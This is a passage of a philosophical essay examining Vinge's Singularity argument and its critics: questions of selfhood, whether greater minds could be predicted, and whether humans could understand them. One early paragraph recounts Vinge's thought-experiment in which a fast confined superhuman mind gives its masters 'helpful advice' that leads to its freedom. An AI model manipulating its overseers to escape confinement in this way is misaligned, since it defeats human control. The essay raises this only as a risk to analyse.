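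The difficulty was evidently real, since these writers had strong professional reasons to overcome it. But an author who wants to portray a greater mind convincingly has to invent its thoughts, which is much harder than following them. A novelist who could never have devised general relativity can still take a course in it. Part of the trouble lay with readers. Vinge told Blaschke that such futures are hard to write about because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human", and readers may lose interest in characters they could easily understand. The wall is good evidence that greater minds are hard to predict and to put in a novel.

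In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge explained the wall by saying that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". But people understand a great deal that they did not create, such as Euclid's proofs.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity comes closer to supplying the missing argument. He draws it while discussing whether people could lock up a superhuman machine and safely use its results, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While the prisoner lives through a year, the masters experience about half a minute. The prisoner would have plenty of time to think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

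The prisoner is only weakly superhuman, with an ordinary mind that runs fast. To show that strong superhumanity would be more than this, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not. The dog would learn a lot about smells and other dogs, but not that there is no largest prime number. The example is a good argument that extra time alone does not make every kind of thought possible.

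In the original essay, Vinge adds in brackets that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version for the Whole Earth Review, omits this remark. The omission is a pity because the more radical kinds of amplification would rewire people. A rewired dog might come to understand prime numbers, but one could ask whether it was still the same dog.

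Vinge's dog example applies to people only if people are to strongly superhuman minds as dogs are to people, and he offers no argument that they are. Unlike dogs, people can ask for an explanation, learn a notation, or write down a result and return to it the next day. In 1998 Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against the view that people could understand higher minds in a general way. The example is also about what a dog could think of unaided, whereas a break in understanding depends on what people could grasp with help.

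Vinge admits that it is "hard to say precisely" what strong superhumanity would be like. He returns to the question in the last part of the essay, where he describes how such minds would communicate, copy themselves and merge, but he does not describe any thought that a human being could not follow. His most detailed account of strong superhumanity therefore supports the argument about selfhood.

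### Why amplification ceased to look safe

Amplification appealed to Vinge because it starts from minds that already work: "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved." He suggested that people and computers play chess in teams and make art together, and that researchers connect computers directly to the nervous system. He had hoped amplification would be a clearly safer route to the Singularity. He gave up that hope partly because people have inherited competitive instincts, and partly because a reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

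Both of these dangers would disappear if amplified people behaved well. Vinge then says that the Singularity "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being", a difficulty that good behaviour could not remove. There is a hint of it in his list of projects, where he suggests that software for teams should treat a group as "a combination organism" and keep its members' expertise separate from "ego issues". In an office, that would mean fewer quarrels, but if fast links joined the members' brains, it could become hard to tell where one member ended and the next began.

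By his 2005 talk, Vinge had warmed to amplification again. He argued that it might allow researchers "to keep up" as the Singularity approached, and so bring some thought and control to events. He still accepted a friend's objection that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage". This second change of mind was about safety and did not solve the problem of the self.

### A loop or a stranger

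Vinge separates that problem from the dangers by supposing that everything has gone well. Humans have become their own successors and remember their roots. They treat unaltered people kindly and can live as long as the universe lasts. He writes that the philosophical problems are intimidating even "in this brightest and kindest world".

Vinge begins with a mind that lives on without growing. He thinks that within a few thousand years it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. He told Kelly that humans do not have enough depth to take advantage of 10,000 years. In *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with notes he added in 2003, Vinge calls Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" the most chilling picture of this fate he had seen.

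Vinge's point must be psychological, that a person would run out of things to think and feel for the first time. He can't mean exact repetition. A closed system with a finite memory and fixed rules must eventually repeat itself, but even a 1,000-bit memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. At a billion states per second, passing through them all would take about 10²⁹² seconds, and 3,000 years is only about 10¹¹ seconds.

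This may also explain an earlier aside that a weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". A mind running at a million times human speed would do 3,000 years of thinking in about a day.

The claim is plausible, but it depends on how much new experience the world keeps providing and how much the person forgets. Someone who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it as if for the first time, so an observer might see a loop even though nothing feels stale to the person in it.

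If Vinge is right about the loop, anyone who wants to live indefinitely has to grow. But when the mind has become great enough and looks back, Vinge asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He told Kelly that a creature a million or a billion times greater than a person would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles a zygote, the single cell from which each human develops. Vinge said this was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly answered that it sounded like birth, and asked whether a zygote dies to become a person.

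Vinge replied by comparing a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, so dark that it looks black. In a bathtub of water the dye still looks quite blue, and in a swimming pool some of the blue is still visible. Towards the end of time, the essence is like a thimbleful of dye in the Atlantic.

The later being in Vinge's 1993 essay is "everything the original was, but so much vastly more", so the original self is still there but makes up a smaller share of the whole. The biological brain's share also shrinks when people merge with machines in Kurzweil's account, yet he calls the result an extension of the person. Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about whether it is enough for the old self to remain as a part, or whether it must still shape the whole.

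The image doesn't answer Kelly's question, which is a good one because hardly anyone thinks that growing up is fatal. A lack of fellow-feeling doesn't settle the matter either, since an adult may feel nothing for the infant she once was and still be numerically identical with her. Vinge has shown that someone who wants to live forever may be securing the future of a being who cares little for anything they care about now, which is a serious disappointment but does not yet amount to death.

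Vinge nevertheless treats growth as a kind of succession. Earlier in the essay, he offers an encouraging precedent for amplification, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive, crystalline life. After the argument about growth, he applies the idea to the individual and writes of "new life growing incrementally out of the old". In Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, the newer life eventually dispensed with the crystals. If the comparison holds, an amplified mind could begin with a person and eventually no longer need that person.

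### Pieces of ego

Vinge observes that ego and self-awareness have been "the bedrock of the hardheaded rationalism of the last few centuries", though some AI researchers were already dismissing self-awareness as a delusion. He argues that intelligence amplification threatens the ego in another way, by changing how quickly minds can exchange their contents. This argument about merging does not depend on anyone living for thousands of years.

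Speech and writing are slow, so most of what a person thinks and remembers stays with that person. Vinge estimates that even an implant carrying 100 bits per second would help some stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. Transferring a billion-bit memory would take 116 days over the first link and 17 minutes over the second. With a fast enough link, a person could consult a friend's memories as easily as their own, and it would matter much less whose brain held them.

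Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying speeds. He asks what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem. His argument about growth raises doubt about whether the individual at the end is the same as the one at the beginning, but these changes make it unclear how many individuals there are. In the original essay, Vinge writes that amplification undercuts "the importance of ego", and in the Whole Earth Review version he changes this to "our concept of ego". The revision fits the argument better because a self could become unimportant and still have clear boundaries.

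Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, found two existing examples of such loose boundaries. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes directly, so even the losers in their competition often contribute to later solutions. Business corporations merge and split, and their knowledge can outlive them. He imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that would form very large minds to work on a hard problem and later break up into "smaller souls (perhaps of merely human size)". He wrote that this would undermine the notion of a persistent self, but that "it need not be a cruel world".

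Both models, bacteria and corporations, show how knowledge could survive the loss of boundaries. But they don't show what that loss would be like for a person, because they have no inner life to lose. Employees remain the same people after their companies merge, but two people who merge may no longer exist afterward.

### However kindly it comes about

Vinge writes that the new era will be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". He bases this claim on things people hope for: to go on living, to become wiser and to "truly know one another". But knowing another person completely would require removing the barrier between their mind and one's own. The same change would bring both closeness and the loss of separate selves, so better intentions could not prevent that loss while keeping the closeness.

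Even so, the change would affect only people who accepted it. Vinge's ideal world still includes unaltered people, whose selves would remain as bounded as they are now, though they might understand little of what went on around them. A cautious person might also accept a longer life but refuse to be copied. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge argues that advances in automation are so advantageous that anyone who forbids them just lets someone else get them first. This could explain why few people would hold out for long, but it reintroduces the competitive pressure that his ideal world was supposed to be free of.

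Vinge declines to say whether the outcome would be good. He finds it close to "our happiest dreams" and also a lot like the worst case he described earlier. There, minds of roughly human ability serve as components of larger ones, some of them with a single-minded dedication that would now put them in a mental hospital. The two futures do resemble each other, since in both human-sized minds become parts of something greater.

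Vinge argues that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only slow connections between them. Much of ordinary morality depends on separate persons. For example, a promise binds the person who made it, and a court punishes the person who committed the crime. If a mind commits a fraud, divides into three and later merges with its victim, it is hard to say whom the court should punish or compensate.

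But "immutable" is too strong, because people already hold one another to promises through decades of change. Some moral judgements also don't depend on how many selves there are. If a component of a larger mind is suffering, that is bad whether or not the component is a separate person, and checking for such suffering is an obvious way to tell Vinge's dream from his nightmare. Vinge himself thinks some ethics would still apply. He cites a rule he attributes to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and suggests that the speed of the connection between minds might help distinguish self from others.

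### What would continue

Several passages in the essay seem to favour continuity. In them, humans would be their own successors, and the new era would belong to a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that may be older than biological life. Although mind and self would be far more changeable, Vinge writes that "much of what we value (knowledge, memory, thought) need never be lost".

None of the things in those brackets is a person. A library preserves knowledge after its authors have died, and a memory copied into a larger mind might survive even if the person it came from does not. Vinge says only that these things "need never be lost", in the same sentence in which he gives up the stable self. He ends the essay by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who used the name God for any mind that has grown "beyond the scale of our comprehension".

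The essay as a whole therefore supports reading the Singularity as a break in both understanding and selfhood, though Vinge argues for the break in selfhood and mostly illustrates the break in understanding. He offers continuity of life and knowledge, which is compatible with the end of particular selves. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, are a parallel. The biologist Lynn Margulis, whose work on cooperation in evolution Vinge cites, championed the theory that they descend from once free-living bacteria. The partnership was enormously successful, but mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

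## Whether greater minds could be predicted or understood

For years Vinge's critics had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds. Contributors to Hanson's 1998 symposium instead objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be "unknowable", a change Vinge remarked on. The word covers two claims, that people could not predict what greater minds would do and that people could not understand it. The claim about prediction fails in any strong form. The claim about understanding is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as understanding.

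### Unpredictability as a separate claim

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, one of the contributors, passed on three senses of "singularity" that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had distinguished. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable through augmentation or uploading. The Inflexion Point is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

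The Transcension concerns what becomes of people, and is easily confused with the Wall, which concerns what people can know in advance. Being unable to predict the future is no evidence that it will be wondrous. Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because discussions of it so often end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything. He compared this to believers ending an argument by appealing to the will of God.

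The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his own contribution, separated three claims: Verticality, that technological progress will become extremely fast; Superintelligence, that minds far beyond the human level will exist; and Unpredictability, that beyond some point people can foresee almost nothing. He asked what one should say if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not. One could say that no Singularity had happened, or that it had happened and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but if greater-than-human intelligence defines the Singularity, then Unpredictability needs an argument of its own.

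Bostrom thought Unpredictability a very strong claim, since it implies that nobody could ever know anything about the world after the Singularity. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. If a government could fund either of two research programmes, and had grounds to think that one gave a 51 per cent chance of a good outcome and the other 49 per cent, even that small difference would be a reason to fund the first. If Unpredictability were true, nobody could ever have grounds for giving the programmes different chances, so the government would have no reason to prefer either.

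This is a problem for anyone who accepts Unpredictability and also recommends a safer route, as Vinge did when he favoured amplification. In his reply to the symposium, Vinge wrote that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if the speculation has some chance of being right. None of this refutes Unpredictability, because a discouraging belief can still be true.

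Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent powers competed, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. His most ambitious proposal, which he called the track hypothesis, was to forecast the future from values. Superintelligent agents would have great power to shape the world as they wanted, so it would settle into whatever state contained the most of what they valued. To predict that state, one would ask what the builders of the first superintelligence were likely to value.

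The argument is weakest where it infers the machine's values from its builders' values. Bostrom accepted that a mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values, and he saw nothing implausible in one whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. The more likely such mistakes are, the less the builders' wishes help to predict what the machine will do. He also admitted that someone might know the general course of the future without knowing most of the details. For example, someone who knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter that required, or imagine what the pleasure would feel like.

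### A fog in place of a wall

Hanson saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". Vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", so the near future is easier to foresee than the far future, and broad outlines can be foreseen further ahead than details. Hanson accepted that uploads, faster minds and self-modification might make the future harder to foresee. But he begged Vinge to disavow the idea of an opaque wall, because the word "unknowable" had led many clever people to stop thinking past a certain point, and some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried.

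The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that to predict is to assign unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Total unpredictability would then mean assigning every imaginable future the same probability, which Nielsen thought ridiculous.

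He looked for predictable features of the future in the limits that physics and mathematics place on any agent. Special relativity gives strong reason to think that no one will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics forbids a device for copying unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology before the technology exists. A superintelligence would face the same limits. It would also face mathematical problems that a computer can solve in principle, but that require impractical amounts of time or memory even in modest cases.

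Nielsen conceded that such limits, which concern what greater minds cannot do, were "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure how much anyone could say about later social, political and economic institutions, which forecasters struggle to predict even in our own society.

In the mailing-list discussion that accompanied the symposium, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that even across an enormous gap between minds, people might predict simple things about posthumans without appreciating the power of their thoughts. He was responding to Vinge's comparisons with animals, which invite people to think that an insect can know nothing about humans. Finney argued that insects have no understanding of anything, so one should ask how well their built-in models of the world work when humans are part of it. A butterfly treats a person as a large moving thing to avoid, and this often saves its life.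 Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for thousands of years.

But a model this crude fails without warning when circumstances change. A moth's sense of direction, for example, worked until people invented lamps. Finney's insects are therefore good evidence that some things would be predictable, but they give little reason to think people could predict the things that mattered most to them.

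### What Vinge conceded

Vinge weakened his claim in stages. In his reply to the symposium he defended a "mild form" of it, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in quality from past progress and be less knowable. On 7 September 1998 Hanson told the mailing list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", and that "qualitatively less understandable" was hard to object to. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some more years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson answered, "O.K. Uncle," and said that as far as he could now see, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans.

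Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because the new wording leaves open whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. "Less understandable" describes a difference of degree, like that between quantum mechanics and the theory of levers, while "qualitatively" suggests the difference in kind that a break in understanding would require. Vinge did not choose between them. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for the stronger version, but wrote that his intuition still supported it. Three days after his two-point summary, he rejected the word "horizon" because it sounded like the horizons of earlier technology, which flexible human minds had been able to accommodate. He thought the coming change would very likely be on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human.

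Over the previous five or ten years, though, he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible: a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good intuition. Vast numbers of simple processes would correlate information beneath its awareness and pass their results to a part that made the decisions. That part might be hardly deeper than a person, but the whole mind would be far more creative and competent. He took the idea of a mind made of many small agents from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

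This picture weakens the claim somewhat, because the creature's decision-making part would have no thoughts that a person could not have. But it also strengthens the claim, because the creature might be unable to explain its best conclusions, much as people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. If it could not give reasons even to itself, people could not learn them by asking.

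Once the word "unknowable" was set aside, Hanson thought the radical part of Vinge's view was its timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants in a billion years might be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky took a stronger position than Vinge. He answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later, he explained how people could know something definite about a mind they could not match.

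Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) is the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. To guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can see, so he would make the same guesses for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win, and that expectation could easily turn out false.

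A spectator can be nearly certain of a chess game's result and still have practically no chance of predicting the moves that lead to it. If Kasparov plays someone rated 800 points below him, the standard chess rating formula gives him an expected score of 0.99 per game, counting a draw as half a point. But a spectator who guesses each of his moves correctly one time in three has a chance of (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in twelve billion billion, of guessing forty in a row.

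Scientists usually predict a system by starting from its present state and working forward, as astronomers do with planets. The spectator skips the steps and reasons from the goal. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to an airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn and doesn't need to know where in the city the trip starts, but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads.

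Vinge was right that people cannot always predict the exact moves of a smarter mind. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty* adds that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions but surer of where those actions will lead. Although named after Vinge, the entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

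An opponent can be hard to predict without being intelligent. A reader of another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Expected Creative Surprises*, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising as a superior one, but that the surprise then makes one more confident of winning. The post describes an imaginary machine that picks chess moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's moves. He would be as uncertain about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but the machine would play much worse. If he gave terrible moves a total probability of 2 per cent each turn, the machine would have about a 55 per cent chance of making at least one terrible move in forty (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The spectator can predict a win for Kasparov because they know his aim and his skill.

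That condition limits what the example shows about the Singularity. No rules fix what a superintelligence wants in the way the rules of chess fix what counts as winning. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can't predict the destination, however good the driver is. A chess program is also confined to the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in the game but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A mind that could act in every area of life would have no such limit. People could expect it to achieve its aims, but this would reassure them only if they knew and approved of those aims.

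So greater minds would not be absolutely unpredictable, since people could still make conditional predictions about them. But predicting what a mind will achieve doesn't require understanding how it does so. A spectator who knows that Kasparov will win may have no idea why his last move was a good one.

### The trouble with goldfish

Hanson argued that whether one mind can understand another in general terms depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. The goldfish comparison assumes instead that comprehension depends on a single scale of intelligence, so that minds as far above people as people are above goldfish would baffle people. But goldfish, Hanson wrote, "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension", so their failure to understand humans is just one instance of their failure to understand anything.

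Hanson pointed to a sharp division in the theories of language, logic and computation between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. He thought the arrival of general language was arguably the most important recent step in evolution because it took humans across that division. If so, a greater mind would surpass humans, but not in the way humans surpass goldfish, because humans and the greater mind would both be general systems.

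He expected that understanding the new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people could not be taught these concepts or develop them unaided. Researchers had already learned a great deal about quantum computers in a few years, before anyone had a useful one. He also thought that even if there was a fixed limit to the complexity an individual could understand, there was none for groups, because groups already understood things that no single member did.

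His other example is weaker. He wrote that some "really stupid" computer systems could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. Such systems stored statements and drew inferences from them. If that counts as understanding, people can certainly understand greater minds, but only in a minimal sense that Vinge did not need to deny.

### People as universal computers

Damien Sullivan, another contributor, used the idea of generality to answer Yudkowsky's early belief in "Powers", beings whose thoughts humans could not understand. Sullivan concluded, in what he called a "very vague thesis", that any person without brain damage can understand the same range of things as any other thinking being.

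The argument rests on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that other machine. Computer scientists call a device that can do this universal. As far as anyone knows, a universal machine with enough time and memory can compute whatever any physical device can. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper, so a person can carry out its steps.

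Sullivan inferred that greater minds could differ from people in speed and memory but not in kind. He thought people might be unable to grasp some ideas because they lack the memory to hold all the parts, but he compared this to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of anything that differed from people in that way.

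He illustrated the point with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a tree of provable theorems grows inside a square representing all truths. A newborn Power might find every theorem people have proved as obvious as counting, and could then quickly explore several more layers of branches. But it would still be inside the square, and a patient human could follow it along the same branches.

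The science-fiction writer Greg Egan defended the same view in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He believed that humans had crossed a threshold that put them on "an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning". He said that if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day, his Amiga 500, a home computer from 1988, could in principle run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, except those that involved responding to outside events in real time. He thought that people could understand whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation told them, given patience and "a very large notebook".

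The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the argument a different basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers. They create explanations by guessing at how the world works and criticising the guesses, whereas a computer can follow a program without understanding it. Deutsch holds that this process can reach any explanation, and that machines can make up for people's limits in speed and memory. He argues that to say another kind of mind could explain things that people never could, even with such help, amounts to declaring the world inexplicable, and is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

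Deutsch's version avoids treating calculation as comprehension, but his last step is too quick, because something humans could never explain might still have a natural explanation that other minds could grasp.

### Running a program and understanding it

In the post *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that human-level minds would not use up everything worth learning. He wrote that some insights are impossible to understand "without having a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design", and that humans are not the maximum. He noted that Egan seemed to believe the opposite.

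Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. People who solve one for the first time learn general ideas they can use on the next puzzle, such as a sequence of turns that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. He was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone to grasp the ideas. He also observed that some insights require other insights first, so a problem that once looked impossible can become merely very difficult. A larger or better-designed brain would extend the same process.

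Egan could accept everything about the chimpanzee, because on his view chimpanzees are below the threshold and people are above it. The dispute is whether there is a second threshold. A contributor to a later discussion, *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* (2011), argued that Egan's view requires a coincidence. Hominids grew more intelligent until they could build an agricultural civilisation, and the intelligence that took would have to be the highest kind possible.

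In the theory of computation, a universal machine can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Even very simple machines can be universal, and adding parts to one makes it faster without enlarging the set of things it can compute. If understanding were like this, the first species to cross the threshold would have the full capacity to understand, even if it were only just over, and this would not require a coincidence.

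But understanding may not be like this. Another contributor to the 2011 discussion had little doubt that, given infinite time and paper, someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain. The chimpanzee would move marks according to rules, and the marks would encode a person working out a geometry proof, but nobody would say the chimpanzee understood geometry. The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1980 with a man in a closed room who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't know a word of the language.

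The argument from universal computation guarantees that people could execute any computation, but not that they could understand it. A person could carry out the steps of a superintelligence's thinking and learn nothing from them, just as a chimpanzee could carry out the steps of a human's thinking without understanding them.

Egan's defenders reasonably answer that people understand a theorem by following an explanation whose steps they grasp, not by simulating the brain of the mathematician who found it. Someone who can get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few equations in mind at once. The chimpanzee grasps none of the steps, so its limits don't show what a person could do with a long explanation.

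### A trillion steps

A greater mind might offer people a proof too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime, even though each step was easy. If the proof had 10¹² steps, a person reading one step per second without sleep would need about 31,700 years to finish it, and a person reading eight hours a day would need about 95,000.

A million readers sharing the work could check the whole proof in under twelve days. If they reported no errors, everyone would have good reason to believe the theorem. But each reader would have seen only a millionth of the argument, so none of them would know why the theorem was true. They would know that it was true in the way the pupil knows from her teacher that the square root of two is not a fraction. Hanson is right that groups can handle more than individuals can, but it is less clear that a group can understand a proof that none of its members understands.

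A longer life wouldn't be enough either. Descartes advised readers of a long deduction to run through it repeatedly, faster each time, until they seemed to see the whole at once. Someone who took 31,700 years to reach the last line of the trillion-step proof would have long forgotten the first, and could not run through it again. Egan's notebook would preserve the lines, but the reader would still have to bring them together in one mind to see how they fit.

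Whether people could understand the proof depends more on its structure than its length. Suppose it divides into a thousand stages, each stage into a thousand smaller ones, and so on through four levels (1,000⁴ = 10¹²). A reader could go through the top level in seventeen minutes and see how the argument works. To check a doubtful point, they could follow a single branch to the bottom in just over an hour. People already understand things too large for one person to grasp in full this way. Sullivan remarked that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, but an engineer can understand how the engines, wings and controls fit together and leave the details of each to colleagues.

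A proof cannot be summarized if each step depends on others scattered throughout, because anything shorter than the whole leaves out something essential. Similarly, fewer than one in a thousand strings of binary digits can be compressed by more than ten digits, because there are not enough shorter strings to stand for them all. A greater mind that could hold a trillion steps at once might see why a theorem with such a proof was true, but be unable to explain it to people in anything shorter than the full proof.

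### Equal computers with unequal resources

Nielsen had raised a more radical form of this difficulty on the mailing list a few weeks before the symposium. In Nielsen (1998), *Re: The Singularity*, he accepted that all universal machines can compute the same functions. But they may need very different physical resources to do it, and for some problems the difference is too great to make up by waiting longer.

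Nielsen's example was the quantum computer. A conventional computer generally needs 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to describe the state of 300 qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So if minds that used quantum computation existed, no person could follow their thinking step by step, even using every atom in the observable universe to store the numbers. Nielsen took this as a counterexample to Sullivan's thesis, because such minds could carry out processes that people could not trace even in principle.

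Hanson asked whether this was the sense of "incomprehensible" that mattered, and the next day Nielsen replied that he did not think it was. He distinguished between superintelligences whose behaviour would be incomprehensible all of the time, some of the time or never. His example showed only that people might be unable to understand the details of some thoughts, though they might still understand the general principles.

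He pointed to the mathematician Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers. Its principle is simple enough to try on the number 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat. The pattern has length four, so the next step is to raise 7 to half that power, which gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the factors of 15.

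For a very large number, the hard part is finding the length of the pattern, and the quantum computer does this part. Nielsen expected that no brain or conventional computer could follow its operations in detail, yet a human invented the method and proved that it works. Similarly, nobody can follow every molecule in a boiling kettle, but thermodynamics explains why the water boils. Nielsen hoped for a similar theory of superintelligent minds, abstract enough to leave out the details but still true.

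His correction shows that we can understand a system without tracing every step, just as Searle's room shows that tracing every step is not enough for understanding. The hope behind the correction is less secure. Thermodynamics works because the details of the molecules average out, so a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture what matters. But a single detail can decide the outcome of a chess game or the validity of a proof, and there is no guarantee that a greater mind's thoughts would average out.

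### Concepts that people could not form

The philosopher Colin McGinn poses the deepest challenge to universality. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp it. More time or faster thinking would not help. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron however long it lives, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason to think human minds are free of such limits.

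McGinn argues that people cannot understand whatever links consciousness to the brain. They know their experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and they find no experiences when they observe the brain. Theories based on those observations add only more physical things. If people have no other sources, they cannot form a concept that connects experiences to neurons. He believes that the link exists and is entirely natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

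Deutsch's argument doesn't address this possibility. Universal computation doesn't rule it out, since a person could manipulate the symbols of a theory without having the concepts that give them meaning.

The evidence for closure is thin, though. Hanson's answer to Vinge's goldfish comparison also applies to the stronger comparison with monkeys, because monkeys have no general language in which to build concepts that they weren't born able to form. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adds in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey isn't even baffled by electrons, because it understands neither the questions about them nor the answers. People are baffled by consciousness, which suggests that they already understand something about it. They might still be unable to answer the questions they can ask, but the comparison with monkeys gives no reason to expect that.

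McGinn's own example also depends on the claim that observation and introspection can never yield a new kind of concept. But physicists have formed concepts, such as that of a quantum state, that resemble nothing anyone has observed. They developed these concepts through mathematics, analogy and repeated failure.

Neither side can settle the matter with examples, because nobody can present a thought that people are unable to have, and no list of things people have understood proves that they could understand everything. Sullivan recognized this and added to his thesis the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

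### Incomprehensible in practice

"Incomprehensible" has taken on several meanings by this point, and most of them do little to support Vinge. It could mean that nobody could foresee anything about greater minds, but the chess spectator is a counterexample. It could mean that nobody could imagine their experiences, which may well be true, but a person blind from birth can master optics without knowing what colours look like. It could also mean that their thoughts would require concepts people could never grasp. This is possible, but no one has given a good reason to believe it.

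People could still be able to understand any given result from greater minds, even if there were too many results to study them all. Suppose greater minds published a trillion results a year and each took a person one month to learn. If all eight billion people alive did nothing but study, each studying different results, they would cover about a tenth of each year's output. They would fall far behind, but any of them could still choose a result and come to understand it.

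Greater minds might still be beyond human understanding, but only in a practical sense. They might reach conclusions whose shortest explanation is too long for a human being to take in, given a human lifetime and a human memory. Sullivan and Egan would call this a difference of degree, and it is one in the sense that a larger memory would remove it. But people who remained as they are would not have that memory, and they could never finish an explanation that takes 31,700 years. Enough important truths with no shorter explanation would cause a break in understanding, even if greater minds had no new kinds of thought.

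How many such truths there are depends on the world as well as on minds, and the most direct way to investigate is to look at what machines have already found. If there were many such truths, people might still know what the greater minds wanted, what they were likely to achieve and what was physically impossible for them. People would be like the spectator at Kasparov's game, except that no commentator could explain why a move was good in the time available.

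## What machine discoveries show about human understanding

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians had to decide for the first time whether to accept a famous proof that no one could read through. Machines have since made discoveries in chess, Go and many parts of mathematics. These cases give some evidence of how much of a machine's discoveries people can absorb.

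### A proof that nobody can survey

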